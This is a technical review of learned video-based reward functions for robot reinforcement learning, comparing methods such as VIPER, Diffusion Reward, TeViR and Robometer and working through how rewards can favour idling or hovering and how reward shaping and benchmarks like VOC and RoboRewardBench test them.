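1. One network compresses each 64 × 64 image into a grid of codes, 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 depending on the benchmark. Each code is one of 1,024 possible values and mostly describes one small area of the image.
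2. A transformer trains on expert videos to predict the codes of the next frame one after another, given the frames before it.
3. Both networks then stay fixed while the robot practises, and the reward at each step is

r = ln p(next frame | recent frames)

The reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of the frame's codes. It would be zero if the network were certain and correct, and it falls as the frame becomes less likely. If all 64 codes of a frame get a probability of 0.99, the reward is −0.64. If six of them cover a moving drawer front and get only 0.5 each, while the rest stay at 0.99, the reward is −4.7.

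Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 simulated tasks without giving the learner any true reward. On 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simple bodies run or balance, agents trained with VIPER came close to agents trained with the true state and a dense reward. On seven Atari games, they approached agents trained on the games' own rewards. On six robot-arm tasks from RLBench, they did better than agents trained on the true reward, which is very sparse in those tasks.

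The training videos showed agents that had already learned the tasks from the true reward, or an arm controlled by a motion planner, and none showed people. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that such footage is not readily available in the real world. In one test, they trained the model on videos of two simulated arms, a Sawyer and a Franka, with only some tasks in common. The Franka then learned a task for which the model had no Franka footage. Both are robot arms, so the embodiment gap between them is smaller than the one between a human and a robot.

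The model also predicts parts of the picture that don't matter. In Pong, the expert videos never showed the opponent scoring, and the learner became erratic once the scoreboard showed a point for the opponent. Masking the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable.

### Why standing still scores well

Suppose the network assigns probability 0.9 to a still scene staying still but 0.3 to the correct movement, because the arm could just as plausibly move faster or along a slightly different path.

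| Twenty steps of | Probability per step | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.1 |
| Correct movement | 0.3 | −1.204 | −24.1 |

Idling scores 22 points higher. Adding a constant to the reward at every step would not change the gap, because both totals would rise by the same amount. A better network might not help either, since 0.3 may be the right probability for a movement with several equally good alternatives.

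Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the problem with simply maximising probability using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, yet it almost never occurs. Similarly, a policy that simply maximises probability looks for the most probable video, even if that video would almost never occur.

They solve this by matching the whole distribution of expert videos, minimising the KL divergence between the robot's videos and the model's. This adds an entropy term, which rewards the robot for varying what it does. Suppose there are three good movements with a probability of 0.3 each, and the robot picks among them at random. The entropy is ln 3, or 1.1 per step, which adds 22 points over twenty steps and brings the total to −2.1, the same as idling. But a robot that always opens the drawer in the same way gets no entropy bonus and stays at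 −24.1.

VIPER uses an exploration bonus for unfamiliar situations instead of computing this entropy. One way to measure unfamiliarity is by how much several predictive models disagree. In the example, the bonus for moving would have to exceed the bonus for idling by at least 1.1 per step. The bonus also shrinks as situations become familiar, so it may be large enough early in training but not later.

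On the Control Suite, behaviour collapsed without the bonus and improved as its weight increased. The robot arm accelerates slowly in the demonstrations, so neighbouring frames look almost the same. Escontrela and colleagues found that the model assigned high likelihood to stationary sequences and that the learned policies rarely moved, so they used only every fourth frame.

If a scene has a 0.9 chance of staying unchanged from each frame to the next, it has about a 0.66 chance of staying unchanged over four frames. Twenty idle steps then score −8.4 instead of −2.1, which is still better than −24.1. The arm did learn its tasks with both changes in place, so the combination can work on expert footage with few pauses. Human video has many more pauses, and every clip of someone resting a hand on the handle would raise the probability the model gives to a still scene.

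### Diffusion Reward

*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. The model generates the next frame from the last two. Its predictions should be similar each time when those frames resemble expert behaviour, and vary when they are unfamiliar. The reward is the negative of the predictions' entropy, so it is higher when they vary less. The robot's actual next image affects the reward only one step later, when it becomes one of the two frames given to the model.

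On seven simulated tasks, repeated predictions were more similar after expert behaviour (0.941 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1) than after random behaviour (0.829).

This does not remove the advantage of idling. With the same probabilities as before, and one other outcome taking the remaining 0.1 in each case, the entropy is 0.33 for the still scene and 1.31 for the moving one. Over twenty steps, the still scene scores −6.5 and the moving one scores −26.3. Idling would score lower only if still scenes were so rare in the training videos that the model's predictions after them varied widely.

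The full reward contains two other terms, and for nine of the ten tasks it is

r = 0.05 × entropy reward + 0.95 × novelty bonus + 1 for success

Huang and colleagues first rescale the entropy reward using its mean and spread on expert videos. If rescaling left the example's numbers unchanged, twenty steps of idling would earn only 0.99 points more than twenty steps of moving, and a single success would just outweigh that difference.

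This mixture did 38% better than the best alternative on seven gripper tasks and 35% better on three tasks with a robot hand. The alternatives included VIPER, and all of them also received the success signal. But when Huang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time on two of the hand tasks, removing either the success signal or the novelty bonus sharply reduced performance. The experiments therefore show that the mixture gets a robot moving, but not that the entropy reward alone does.

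Part of the benefit may come from noise in the reward rather than from information about the task. The reward is noisy because each prediction starts from random noise, and performance fell when Huang and colleagues removed this randomness. They conclude that the noise helps exploration.

This reward may work poorly for opening a drawer. In two door-opening tasks, the total reward dropped near the end of the attempt, just as the robot was about to succeed. Huang and colleagues suggest this happened because the movement of a door is hard to model.

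The training videos again showed only robots, with 20 or 50 simulated recordings per task. Small tests on real hardware used recordings of robots operated by people.

### Generating the whole task

A model that predicts one frame ahead gives a robot little direction over a long task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TeViR*, make this objection and generate the whole task in advance. From the first camera image and a sentence such as "open a drawer", their model produces a sequence of eight images. The reward at each step is the sum of:

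- the similarity between the camera image and the best-matching generated image
- 0.125 for each position that the match lies beyond the first image
- one point if the camera image resembles the last generated image closely enough
- a novelty bonus

The robot has to match the images in order, so it can't skip from the shut drawer to a later stage.

Excluding the novelty bonus, a robot that idles at the start earns about 1 point per step, or 20 over twenty steps. A robot that has reached the sixth image earns about 1.6 per step, or 32.5 over twenty. Getting further therefore earns more reward than waiting, which is not true when the reward is a log-probability. However, images of a shut drawer and an open one are mostly the same, so if the similarity threshold is too low, the robot gets the point for the last image before it has moved. The researchers set this threshold separately for each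 task, between 0.7 and 0.9.

Chen and colleagues also trained policies on eight simulated tasks with no success signal. TeViR did well on all eight, though not always with perfect success. VIPER and Diffusion Reward failed on most of them within two million steps, and on one door-closing task Diffusion Reward learned the behaviour and then lost it. These results support the idea that a whole generated video guides a robot better than a prediction of the next frame. They are only indirect evidence about idling, because the paper does not report that the failed policies stood still. The comparison also relies on Chen and colleagues' own runs of the competing methods.

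The reward can only be as good as the generated video. With one wrong image in eight, success at closing a window fell from 96.7% to 56.7%, and with two it fell to 33.3%. The training data was 30 videos per task from each camera, showing either a scripted robot in simulation or a real arm operated by a person.

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with CogVideoX, a general video generator, and fine-tunes it on robot footage for the main tests. The method, GenReward, generates a video of the task and uses the frame that best matches the task description as a goal image. One part of the reward compares the robot's recent frames with the generated video. The other estimates how likely the current action is to lead to the goal image.

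GenReward adds both parts to the environment's own reward, so it doesn't have to prevent idling by itself. On a bin-picking task, the average return rose from 398 with the environment's dense reward to 822 with GenReward. But it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the content of the video. On a pick-and-place task, the return was 454 with the dense reward, 796 with GenReward, and still 574 with GenReward when the generated videos contained errors such as objects teleporting. The comparison with the video also adds little reward, at most 0.01 every 128 steps in episodes of 256 steps.

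*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (2024) doesn't use a task video. Its method, TADPoLe, uses a diffusion model without further training to score how well the robot's images fit a sentence. With this reward, a simulated humanoid, a dog and a robot arm learned new behaviours. One stated limitation is that a user can't easily control how much each word affects the reward, which would be a problem for the word "middle" in "open the middle drawer". In the bin-picking comparison by Wang and colleagues, the arm trained with TADPoLe never touched the object.

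### How far human video alone has gone

None of these systems learned its tasks from video of people. General video and image generators were presumably pre-trained on many videos and images of people, but that is different from learning a task reward from human demonstrations.

Training VIPER on clips of hands would probably make the standing-still problem worse. A network that has never seen a gripper can still predict a motionless one by copying the previous frame. Once the gripper moves, the network has to predict how an unfamiliar object will look in its new position. The robot would then lose reward for moving, even when it moves in the right direction.

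One option is to make the robot look like the demonstrator first. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XIPER, which trains a second network to translate the robot's images into the style of the expert videos, then applies VIPER's reward. The translator learns from random behaviour in both settings and needs no matching pairs of images. XIPER keeps VIPER's exploration bonus, which protects against idling. It beat its competitors on most of 11 simulated tasks, but the expert videos were also simulated, and the differences it had to bridge were a change of colour and a thicker body.

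The closest thing to a reward from human video alone predicts the motion of the object instead of the whole picture. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, software tracks points on the relevant objects in egocentric videos of people doing a task. A network learns where each point will be in the next frame. When the robot practises, its reward is

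r = Σ max( cos(predicted motion, observed motion), 0 )

summed over the tracked points. The cosine is 1 when a point moves in exactly the predicted direction and 0 when it moves at right angles to it.

With ten points on the drawer front, a robot that pulls in the right direction for twenty steps gets a reward of 200. An idle robot has no motion to compare and should get zero, so the reward correctly ranks pulling above idling. But tracked points can jitter in practice. If they jitter in random directions, the positive part of the cosine averages 1/π, or 0.32, and an idle robot would get about 64 over the same twenty steps unless the software filters out small movements.

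The formula also doesn't penalize backward movement, and its cosine doesn't measure how far a point moves. A robot that repeatedly pulls the drawer out a little and pushes it back could collect reward on every pull, and over a long attempt it might collect more than a robot that opens the drawer and stops.

Even so, this reward worked on real robots in experiments covering three tasks. About an hour of practice could raise the success rate on a task by over 30%, and the policies matched or outperformed earlier methods. The reward came from human video, but the policy started from ten robot demonstrations. The videos also showed people doing the robot's task, such as opening a microwave, so the experiments don't show that the reward works on tasks missing from the footage.

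Some related work also follows objects or hands instead of whole images:

- *Dream2Flow* (2025) extracts the three-dimensional motion of objects from generated videos. Policies rewarded for following this motion did about as well as policies rewarded using the objects' true state, on three different robots. In its tests on real robots, which use the same object motion, failures included objects that changed shape in the generated video or appeared from nowhere.
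- *GenFlowRL* (2025) also rewards a robot for following generated object motion, learned from data on several kinds of body, but adds a sparse reward based on the state of the task.
- *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) rewards robot hands for following a model of human movement. On a grasp-and-lift task, three different hands did about as well as with a dense reward based on privileged information.

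All three give a robot something to follow, so standing still should earn little once the target starts to move.

### What each reward costs to compute

An embedding distance such as VIP's needs one pass of an image network per step, because the goal's embedding can be stored. The other rewards compare roughly as follows:

| Reward | Video of the task | Work per reward |
|---|---|---|
| VIP | People | One image encoding |
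| VIPER | Simulated experts | Image encoding, then one transformer pass over about 1,000 codes or more |
| XIPER | Simulated experts | VIPER's work plus image translation |
| Diffusion Reward | Robots | Image encoding, then ten denoising steps |
| TeViR | Robots | One image encoding per camera, plus one video generation per attempt |
| GenReward | Robots, in the main tests | Encoding of 16 frames every 128 steps, plus the goal-image estimate |
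| Motion prediction | People | Point tracking and one prediction |

Once TeViR has generated its video, it needs only slightly more computation per step than an embedding distance. Escontrela and colleagues tried VIPER with a video model that needed up to eight passes per frame instead of one. This made the reward about eight times slower to compute and overall training 2.5 times slower, which implies that computing the original reward took about a fifth of the training time.

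Diffusion Reward processed 86.4 frames per second on one graphics card, so each reward took at most 12 milliseconds. Averaging four predictions instead of using one lowered the speed to 45.9 frames per second. Either speed is fast enough for a real arm that acts ten times a second. But in simulation, computing rewards for three million steps at 12 milliseconds each takes ten hours.

Most of the training time GenReward adds comes before the robot starts to practise. Fine-tuning the video generator took seven days on 16 A100 graphics cards. Training a policy for a million steps then took 106 hours, compared with 102 hours using the environment's reward alone.

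## Turning a score into a reward the learner can use

Each method described so far scores an image, a step or a clip. A robot can learn very different behaviour from the same score, depending on how the designer turns it into a reward.

### Paying the score or paying its change

The simplest reward is the robot's current score at every step. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and an attempt lasts up to 100 steps. A robot that hovers beside a nearly open drawer, at a score of 0.8, collects a total reward of 80. A robot that finishes at step 20 collects at most 20 if success ends the attempt, and only about 10 if its score rises evenly. The robot therefore gets far more reward for hovering than for finishing, even though every score is correct.

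A success bonus would have to exceed 60 points to reverse this. Letting the attempt continue after success would also work, because the robot would earn a point for the open drawer at each of the remaining 80 steps. But it would spend most of its practice time holding a drawer that is already open.

The alternative is to pay the change in score from one step to the next. Over a whole attempt the changes add up to

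(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_(T−1)) = s_T − s₀

In the sum, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last score minus the first. The robot that stops at 0.8 therefore earns nothing more by hovering, and its total stays at 0.8 points, while the robot that opens the drawer gets 1.

Rewards are guaranteed to cancel only when they are calculated as differences between scores. TimeRewarder and VLAC predict the change directly, so their predictions may not cancel. If a network predicts +0.10 for pulling the drawer out a little and −0.08 for pushing it back, each round trip adds 0.02, and fifty round trips give as much reward as opening the drawer. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that errors can accumulate along a chain of such comparisons.

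*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits this error by predicting forward progress as a share of what remains. If the running total is 0.6, a prediction of 0.5 moves it halfway to 1, to 0.8. Backward steps are predicted as a share of the progress made so far, so the total can still drift but always stays between 0 and 1.

### Potential-based shaping

A learner that discounts later rewards can still profit from plain changes. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that gains 0.5 by pulling the drawer halfway out and loses it again ten steps later comes out 0.048 ahead, because the loss comes later and counts for less. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a form of extra reward that avoids this:

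F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, γ is the discount, and Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. If Φ is the progress score, the robot receives a reward of −0.005 per step for holding the drawer half open and exactly zero for the round trip.

The designer adds F to the reward that defines the task. By the theorem, the sum has the same best policies as the original reward, however poor the score is. The potentials at later states again cancel, so over an endless attempt with a bounded potential, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the result as a shift of every policy's return by the same constant.

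*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant, this form is the only change to the reward for transitions that preserves the best policies without further assumptions about the task.

A bad potential can still waste practice time. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this extra reward makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't get the reward but starts its value estimates from the potential. The score therefore acts like a first guess that experience can correct.

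The theorem protects less than it may seem to:

- It needs a task reward to protect. With F alone, every policy has the same return and the robot has nothing to optimise.
- *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that it covers endless tasks and tasks with an absorbing final state. If the designer cuts attempts off after 240 steps, with a discount of 0.995, a robot that ends at a score of 0.8 keeps 0.24 points that should have cancelled. Counting the potential after the last step as zero removes them.
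- It describes the best policy, which a practical learner may never find. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) makes this point about algorithms that have to stop in a reasonable time.

### What VIP's reward preserves

VIP pays the plain change in its score S, the negative distance to the goal image. Ma and colleagues split this reward into two parts:

S(o′) − S(o) = (1 − γ)S(o′) + [ γS(o′) − S(o) ]

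The bracketed term is potential-based shaping with S as the potential. They conclude that the reward preserves the optimal policy, which is true, but that policy is optimal for the remaining term, (1 − γ)S(o′). This term also comes from the learned distance, so the formula has no term for whether the drawer is open.

Suppose the distance to the goal image starts at 10. One policy moves the arm to its position in the goal image but leaves the drawer shut, which reduces the distance to 2 after five steps. Another opens the drawer and reduces the distance to 0, but only after thirty steps. With a discount of 0.98, the first policy earns a reward of 8 × 0.98⁵, or 7.2, and the second earns 10 × 0.98³⁰, or 5.5. A learner maximizing this reward would leave the drawer shut, even though the learned distance correctly ranks the open drawer as closer to the goal. A discount nearer to 1 would reverse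 the order of the rewards, but no discount would do so if the network gave the shut drawer the smaller distance.

Adding VIP's score as shaping to a true success signal would keep the original task as the goal. Tan and colleagues argue for this kind of shaping because dense rewards added naively can draw a policy towards high-scoring intermediate steps, which they call a semantic trap. This approach requires a person or an automated detector to recognise success.

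### Scaling and smoothing

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but doubling only the progress term changes its weight relative to a success bonus or a per-step penalty. Zhang and colleagues note that scores from VLMs used without training often need to be normalized first.

Rescaling each attempt's scores to run from 0 to 1 makes a failed attempt that peaked at 0.3 end as high as a successful one. Liang and colleagues skipped this step when they used TOPReward to compare attempts, because most attempts would otherwise have finished near 1.

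Adding a constant to a potential doesn't change the best policy, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that it can change how much the shaping helps. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that stands still at a score of 0.8 gets a shaping reward of −0.008 per step. If the designer subtracts 1 from every score, the robot gets +0.002 instead, so a learner with little other experience might start by standing still.

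The case for smoothing is strongest when the reward is the change in score from one step to the next. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, the average true change is 0.01 per step. Random errors of 0.05 in each score become errors of about 0.07 in each difference, seven times the signal. These errors mostly cancel over the whole attempt, but the learner has to work out from individual steps which actions helped. In Ma and colleagues' recordings from a real robot arm, most of them successful demonstrations, the distance to the goal rose on 24% of steps when measured with VIP and 44% when measured with CLIP.

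Tan and colleagues smooth the progress score by averaging three estimates, one counted up from the previous step, one measured from the start and one measured back from the goal. An optional version changes the score less when the last two estimates disagree. Suppose the score was 0.4 and the latest step looks like a gain of 0.1. If the estimates from the start and the goal are both 0.6, the new score is 0.55. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the average is the same, but the optional version, with its sensitivity to disagreement set to 2, gives only 0.42. Disagreement tends to be larger in unfamiliar scenes, so this version limits false jumps there. It can also delay the drop in score when the gripper really slips off the handle.

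### Robometer's recipe

Liang and colleagues published a complete recipe for practice on a real arm. The arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. They kept an existing robot policy, π₀, fixed and trained a small network to choose the random noise from which π₀ generates its movements. The reward worked as follows:

1. Each step costs one point, except the step on which the task succeeds, which costs nothing.
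2. Robometer's progress estimate, between 0 and 1, is added at every step.
3. The attempt ends as a success when Robometer's success probability for the latest frame exceeds 0.6. Otherwise it ends after 240 steps.
4. The discount is 0.995.

This reward still includes the score itself, but the one-point penalty per step means the robot no longer gains by hovering. In the earlier example, 100 steps at a score of 0.8 now total −20 instead of 80. Finishing at step 20 gives at worst −19, even if the progress estimate stays at zero. The penalty and the early ending depend on each other. If attempts always lasted 240 steps, subtracting a point per step would lower every total equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

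The recipe isn't potential-based, so it can change which successful route is best. Ignoring the discount, a route that spends 20 steps at a progress of 0.2 loses 16 points, while one that spends 40 steps at 0.7 loses 12, so the slower route scores higher. Rewarding the discounted change in progress, on top of a fixed penalty per step, would keep the quickest route best. However, the level of progress is less noisy than the change, and with 40 minutes of practice, lower noise may matter more than keeping the quickest route best.

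In both versions, the same network produces the success signal and the progress score. The theorem would then preserve the quickest way to trigger the success detector, and the detector's errors would become errors in the task itself.

For a task with two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, the penalty was two points per step in the first stage and one in the second. With progress added, the reward for each step is between −2 and −1 in the first stage and at least −1 in the second. This gives the learner an incentive to reach the second stage even when the progress estimates are poor. When the detector fired in the first stage, the software changed the instruction and gave the arm another 200 steps.

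Anyone who uses the released model has to rebuild these parts. The version of Liang and colleagues' model in Hugging Face's LeRobot library returns only the latest progress estimate or, optionally, a success flag of 1 or 0.

### Weighting demonstrations, planning and practice

A score can also guide a robot without any trial and error. In reward-weighted regression, a policy copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that earned more reward. The version Ma and colleagues used with VIP minimises

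loss = −E[ exp( τR(o, o′) ) × ln π(a | o) ]

where a is the recorded action, R is the change in score that followed it and τ is called the temperature. At τ = 0 every action has the same weight, which is ordinary imitation. At τ = 0.1 an action with a reward of 1 counts 1.1 times as much as one with a reward of 0, and at τ = 1 it counts 2.7 times as much. Adding a constant to the rewards has no effect, because it multiplies all the weights equally, but their scale matters. Ma and colleagues used 0.1 for three tasks and 1 for closing a drawer, where 20 of the 30 recordings were failures.

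This use tolerates a rough score because an error in the score makes the policy copy the wrong recorded action more often, but can't lead it to an action that no recording contains. But the weight depends only on the immediate change in score, so backing off to get a better grip gets less weight even if the drawer then opens.

Relabelling old data places more demands on the score. The score supplies rewards for recorded attempts, and offline reinforcement learning uses them to estimate which actions led to the most reward later on. Scores must be comparable between attempts because the method can combine good parts of different attempts. Liang and colleagues relabelled successful and failed recordings this way and tried discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Robometer's rewards worked best at 0.9, where a reward 50 steps away has almost no weight. Frequent rewards make such a short horizon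 workable, but the short horizon also makes a later success less likely to correct a misleading score.

A planner only has to rank candidate action sequences. With VIP, the intermediate scores cancel when the changes along a sequence are added up, so the ranking depends only on the last image. The score needs no particular scale, but it must rank the best candidate first. A larger search is more likely to include an image that the network scores too highly. When Ma and colleagues gave their planner more candidates, R3M and an ordinary image-recognition network often did worse, unlike VIP.

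Online reinforcement learning needs the most accurate score. As the policy learns from the score, it reaches scenes that appear in neither the training videos nor any recording, so an error that is rare at first can become common. The score can be less accurate when it is used for shaping alongside a reliable success signal, because it then only has to speed up learning.

### How many scores, and how soon

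The uses also differ in how many scores they need. With the settings above, the numbers are roughly:

| Use | Scores needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting 20 demonstrations of 50 steps | 1,000 | Before training |
| Relabelling old data | One per recorded frame | Before training |
| Planning with VIP and 32 candidates | 32 per movement, or 1,600 over 50 movements | Before each movement |
| One full attempt under Robometer's recipe | 240 | Before the learner trains on the attempt |

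An embedding distance takes little enough compute for any of these. Robometer has about 4 billion parameters and takes up to eight frames for each score, so scoring a full attempt can mean processing nearly 2,000 images. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single image gives a quick answer, while a longer clip gives better evidence of what has already happened but is harder to use during practice.

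Liang and colleagues avoided waiting for each score by storing each attempt first and adding the rewards in a separate process. Their 10,000 steps took about 40 minutes, or 0.24 seconds per step. If the arm had paused for a quarter of a second for each score, the session would have taken about twice as long. Progress scores can arrive late because the learner trains only between attempts, but the result of the success check is needed during the attempt because it determines whether the arm keeps moving.

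## Testing the reward before any policy is trained

Researchers can test a reward on recorded rollouts in minutes, before training a robot arm with it for hours. The easiest tests to run use only successful videos, but a bad reward can easily pass them.

### Curves on successful videos

The usual first step is to plot the score over a successful attempt and look at the curve. Ma and colleagues call this an "eye-test" in their GVL paper and point out that earlier papers applied it to only a few selected videos.

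For VIP, Ma and colleagues instead counted the steps on which the distance to the goal rose, which should be few in a successful attempt. On their 50-frame recordings from a real arm, the full comparison was:

| Network | Steps on which the distance rose |
|---|---|
| VIP | 24.3% |
| R3M | 32.3% |
| ResNet50, trained on labelled photographs | 36.6% |
| MoCo, trained on photographs without labels | 38.0% |
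| CLIP | 43.8% |

A distance that moved at random would rise on half of the steps, and CLIP's did only slightly better. VIP's distance rose on 24% of steps, or about 12 times per recording, and each rise would penalise the robot. Some of these penalties may be correct, because the arm can briefly move the wrong way even in a good attempt, and the recordings for closing a drawer included 20 failures.

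The size of each reward matters too, because one large false penalty can outweigh many small rewards. VIP gave a small positive reward on about 20% more steps than R3M, and an extreme reward, positive or negative, on far fewer.

A network that gives every image the same embedding would produce no rises in distance, so the tester should also check that the distance falls by a useful amount from the first frame to the last. If the goal image is the last frame of the same video, the lighting and the arm's final position match exactly, and plain image similarity may be enough to make the distance fall. A photograph of the open drawer from another day makes the test harder.

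In a simulator, the tester can also compare the learned reward with a hand-written one. VIP made this comparison in FrankaKitchen on the planner's own attempts and found correlations with an R² of up to 0.95. This test is harder than one on demonstrations because the planner searches for images that score well, so it tends to find the network's mistakes.

The figures look better than they are for two reasons. The 0.95 is the highest value among 36 combinations of task and camera. The hand-written reward also gives credit for the arm's position and for approaching the object, so a network that followed only the arm would still correlate with it somewhat. Ma and colleagues separately measured how far the robot and the object were from their positions in the goal image as the planner worked. VIP brought both closer on most tasks, while several other networks moved the robot further away on average.

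### Value-order correlation

Ma and colleagues define value-order correlation (VOC) as the rank correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a video and the frames' true order. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that sorting the frames by score puts them in the right order.

Suppose a model scores five frames of a drawer being opened:

| Frame | Score | Rank of the score | Difference from the frame number |
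|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 |

With n frames and a difference d for each, the usual formula without ties is

VOC = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here the squared differences add up to 2, so the VOC is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

A model that ignores the images and outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 gets a perfect VOC of 1, even on a video of an arm waving in empty air. It can also score higher than a correct model. If a person opening a drawer spends the first three frames finding the handle, the drawer's true opening might be 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. A model that outputs exactly these numbers gets a VOC of only 0.89 when the three tied frames are given their average rank.

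One quick way to check whether the model is scoring elapsed time instead of progress is to feed it a still image of the shut drawer, repeated for the length of a normal attempt. The score should stay flat.

VOC also does not depend on the size of the scores. Multiplying all five scores by 0.01 leaves VOC unchanged, although the resulting reward might be too small to matter next to a per-step penalty.

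GVL shuffles the frames, so it can't get a high VOC just by counting them. On the 250 two-armed tasks, its VOC was positive for just over 60% of recordings when the prompt contained no example and for 90% when it contained one demonstration. On a set of 13 tasks, the average VOC kept rising as Ma and colleagues added more demonstrations, up to five.

Ma and colleagues also used VOC to judge the recordings. GVL averaged 0.74 on RT-1, a collection of robot demonstrations, and 0.51 on Bridge, but only 0.19 on QT-Opt, where robots gathered much of the data without a person controlling them. DROID also consists of demonstrations but averaged −0.01. Many of the low-scoring DROID videos they watched had poor camera angles or an arm that hid the object. A low VOC can therefore result from a bad model, a bad attempt or a badly placed camera.

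RoboNet, a collection of largely unplanned robot movements, averaged −0.85. Aimless motion should give a value near zero, so a figure this low suggests the model ordered the frames backwards for some systematic reason.

*OpenGVL* (2025) turns GVL's method into an open benchmark for comparing VLMs and uses the same method to find faulty recordings in public datasets. The benchmark covers six tasks and 14 models, according to Lee and colleagues, and contains only successful demonstrations. *OpenGVL* used a single prompt and a temperature of 1.0, at which a model's answers vary between runs. Small gaps between models may therefore reflect the prompt or chance.

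VOC suits tasks whose frames have only one sensible order, such as opening a drawer. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it is a poor fit for tasks that repeat the same positions, such as wiping a table or stirring a pot.

### Separating successes from failures

Zhang and colleagues argue that testing a reward only on successful demonstrations can't show whether it measures progress or just elapsed time. A test set for the drawer should also include attempts where the arm stops halfway, slips off the handle, pushes the drawer shut again, or opens the upper drawer.

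VOC can distinguish some failed attempts from successes if the model doesn't know the frame order. Ma and colleagues recorded 1,000 attempts at each of six simulated tasks, using policies that succeeded about half the time, and classified an attempt as successful when its VOC exceeded 0.5. This method classified 71% of attempts correctly without an example and 75% with one, compared with 62% when they asked the same VLM directly whether the attempt had succeeded. Misclassifying one attempt in four is tolerable for filtering demonstrations, but it is a high error rate for a reward.

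#### RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues test the grade given at the end of an attempt. Their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 examples from 14 kinds of robot and shares no task descriptions with RoboReward's training set. A thousand examples are real attempts from RoboArena, and the rest come from the same procedure as the training data. A person checked whether each grade fitted the video and instruction, and the researchers discarded examples that failed. Since the checkers saw a proposed grade instead of giving their own, they may have accepted some borderline grades.

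The measure is the mean absolute error on the scale from 1 to 5. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Some of the results for 22 models were:

| Rank | Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
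| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

These general models date from 2025, so the ranking is already old, but the pattern of errors will probably last longer. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one group of recordings and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B ranked first overall but had an error of 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate for a particular arm and camera.

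The overall figure also barely reflects performance on real failures. Lee and colleagues average over groups of recordings, and their results imply that RoboArena has a weight of about 5%, although it supplies 35% of the examples. On RoboArena alone, the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini.

An average error can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose one model gives each of four failed drawer attempts a 2 instead of a 1. Another grades three of them correctly but gives the fourth, in which the arm opened the upper drawer, a 5 instead of a 1. Both models have an average error of 1, but only the second would strongly reward a policy for opening the wrong drawer.

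#### Robometer's ranking test

Liang and colleagues test whether better attempts end with higher scores. They collected 976 recordings at three institutions, covering six kinds of body, including human hands, and chose setups that none of the compared models had been trained on.

The ranking score is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a failed attempt ends with a reward of 0.7, a partial success with 0.5 and a full success with 0.9, two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so τ is 1/3.

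| Model | VOC on successes | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B, without its goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ReWiND, a smaller network without a VLM | 0.51 | 0.01 |

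The VOC here is an ordinary correlation with time, not a rank correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with the GVL figures above. It falls when progress is uneven, even if every frame is in the right order.

A τ of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs were in the right order, if there were no ties. RoboReward has only five grades, so it often gives different attempts the same grade, and a tie adds nothing to τ. This may explain part of its lower τ. The larger RoboReward model was slightly worse than the smaller one here, although it was clearly better on RoboRewardBench.

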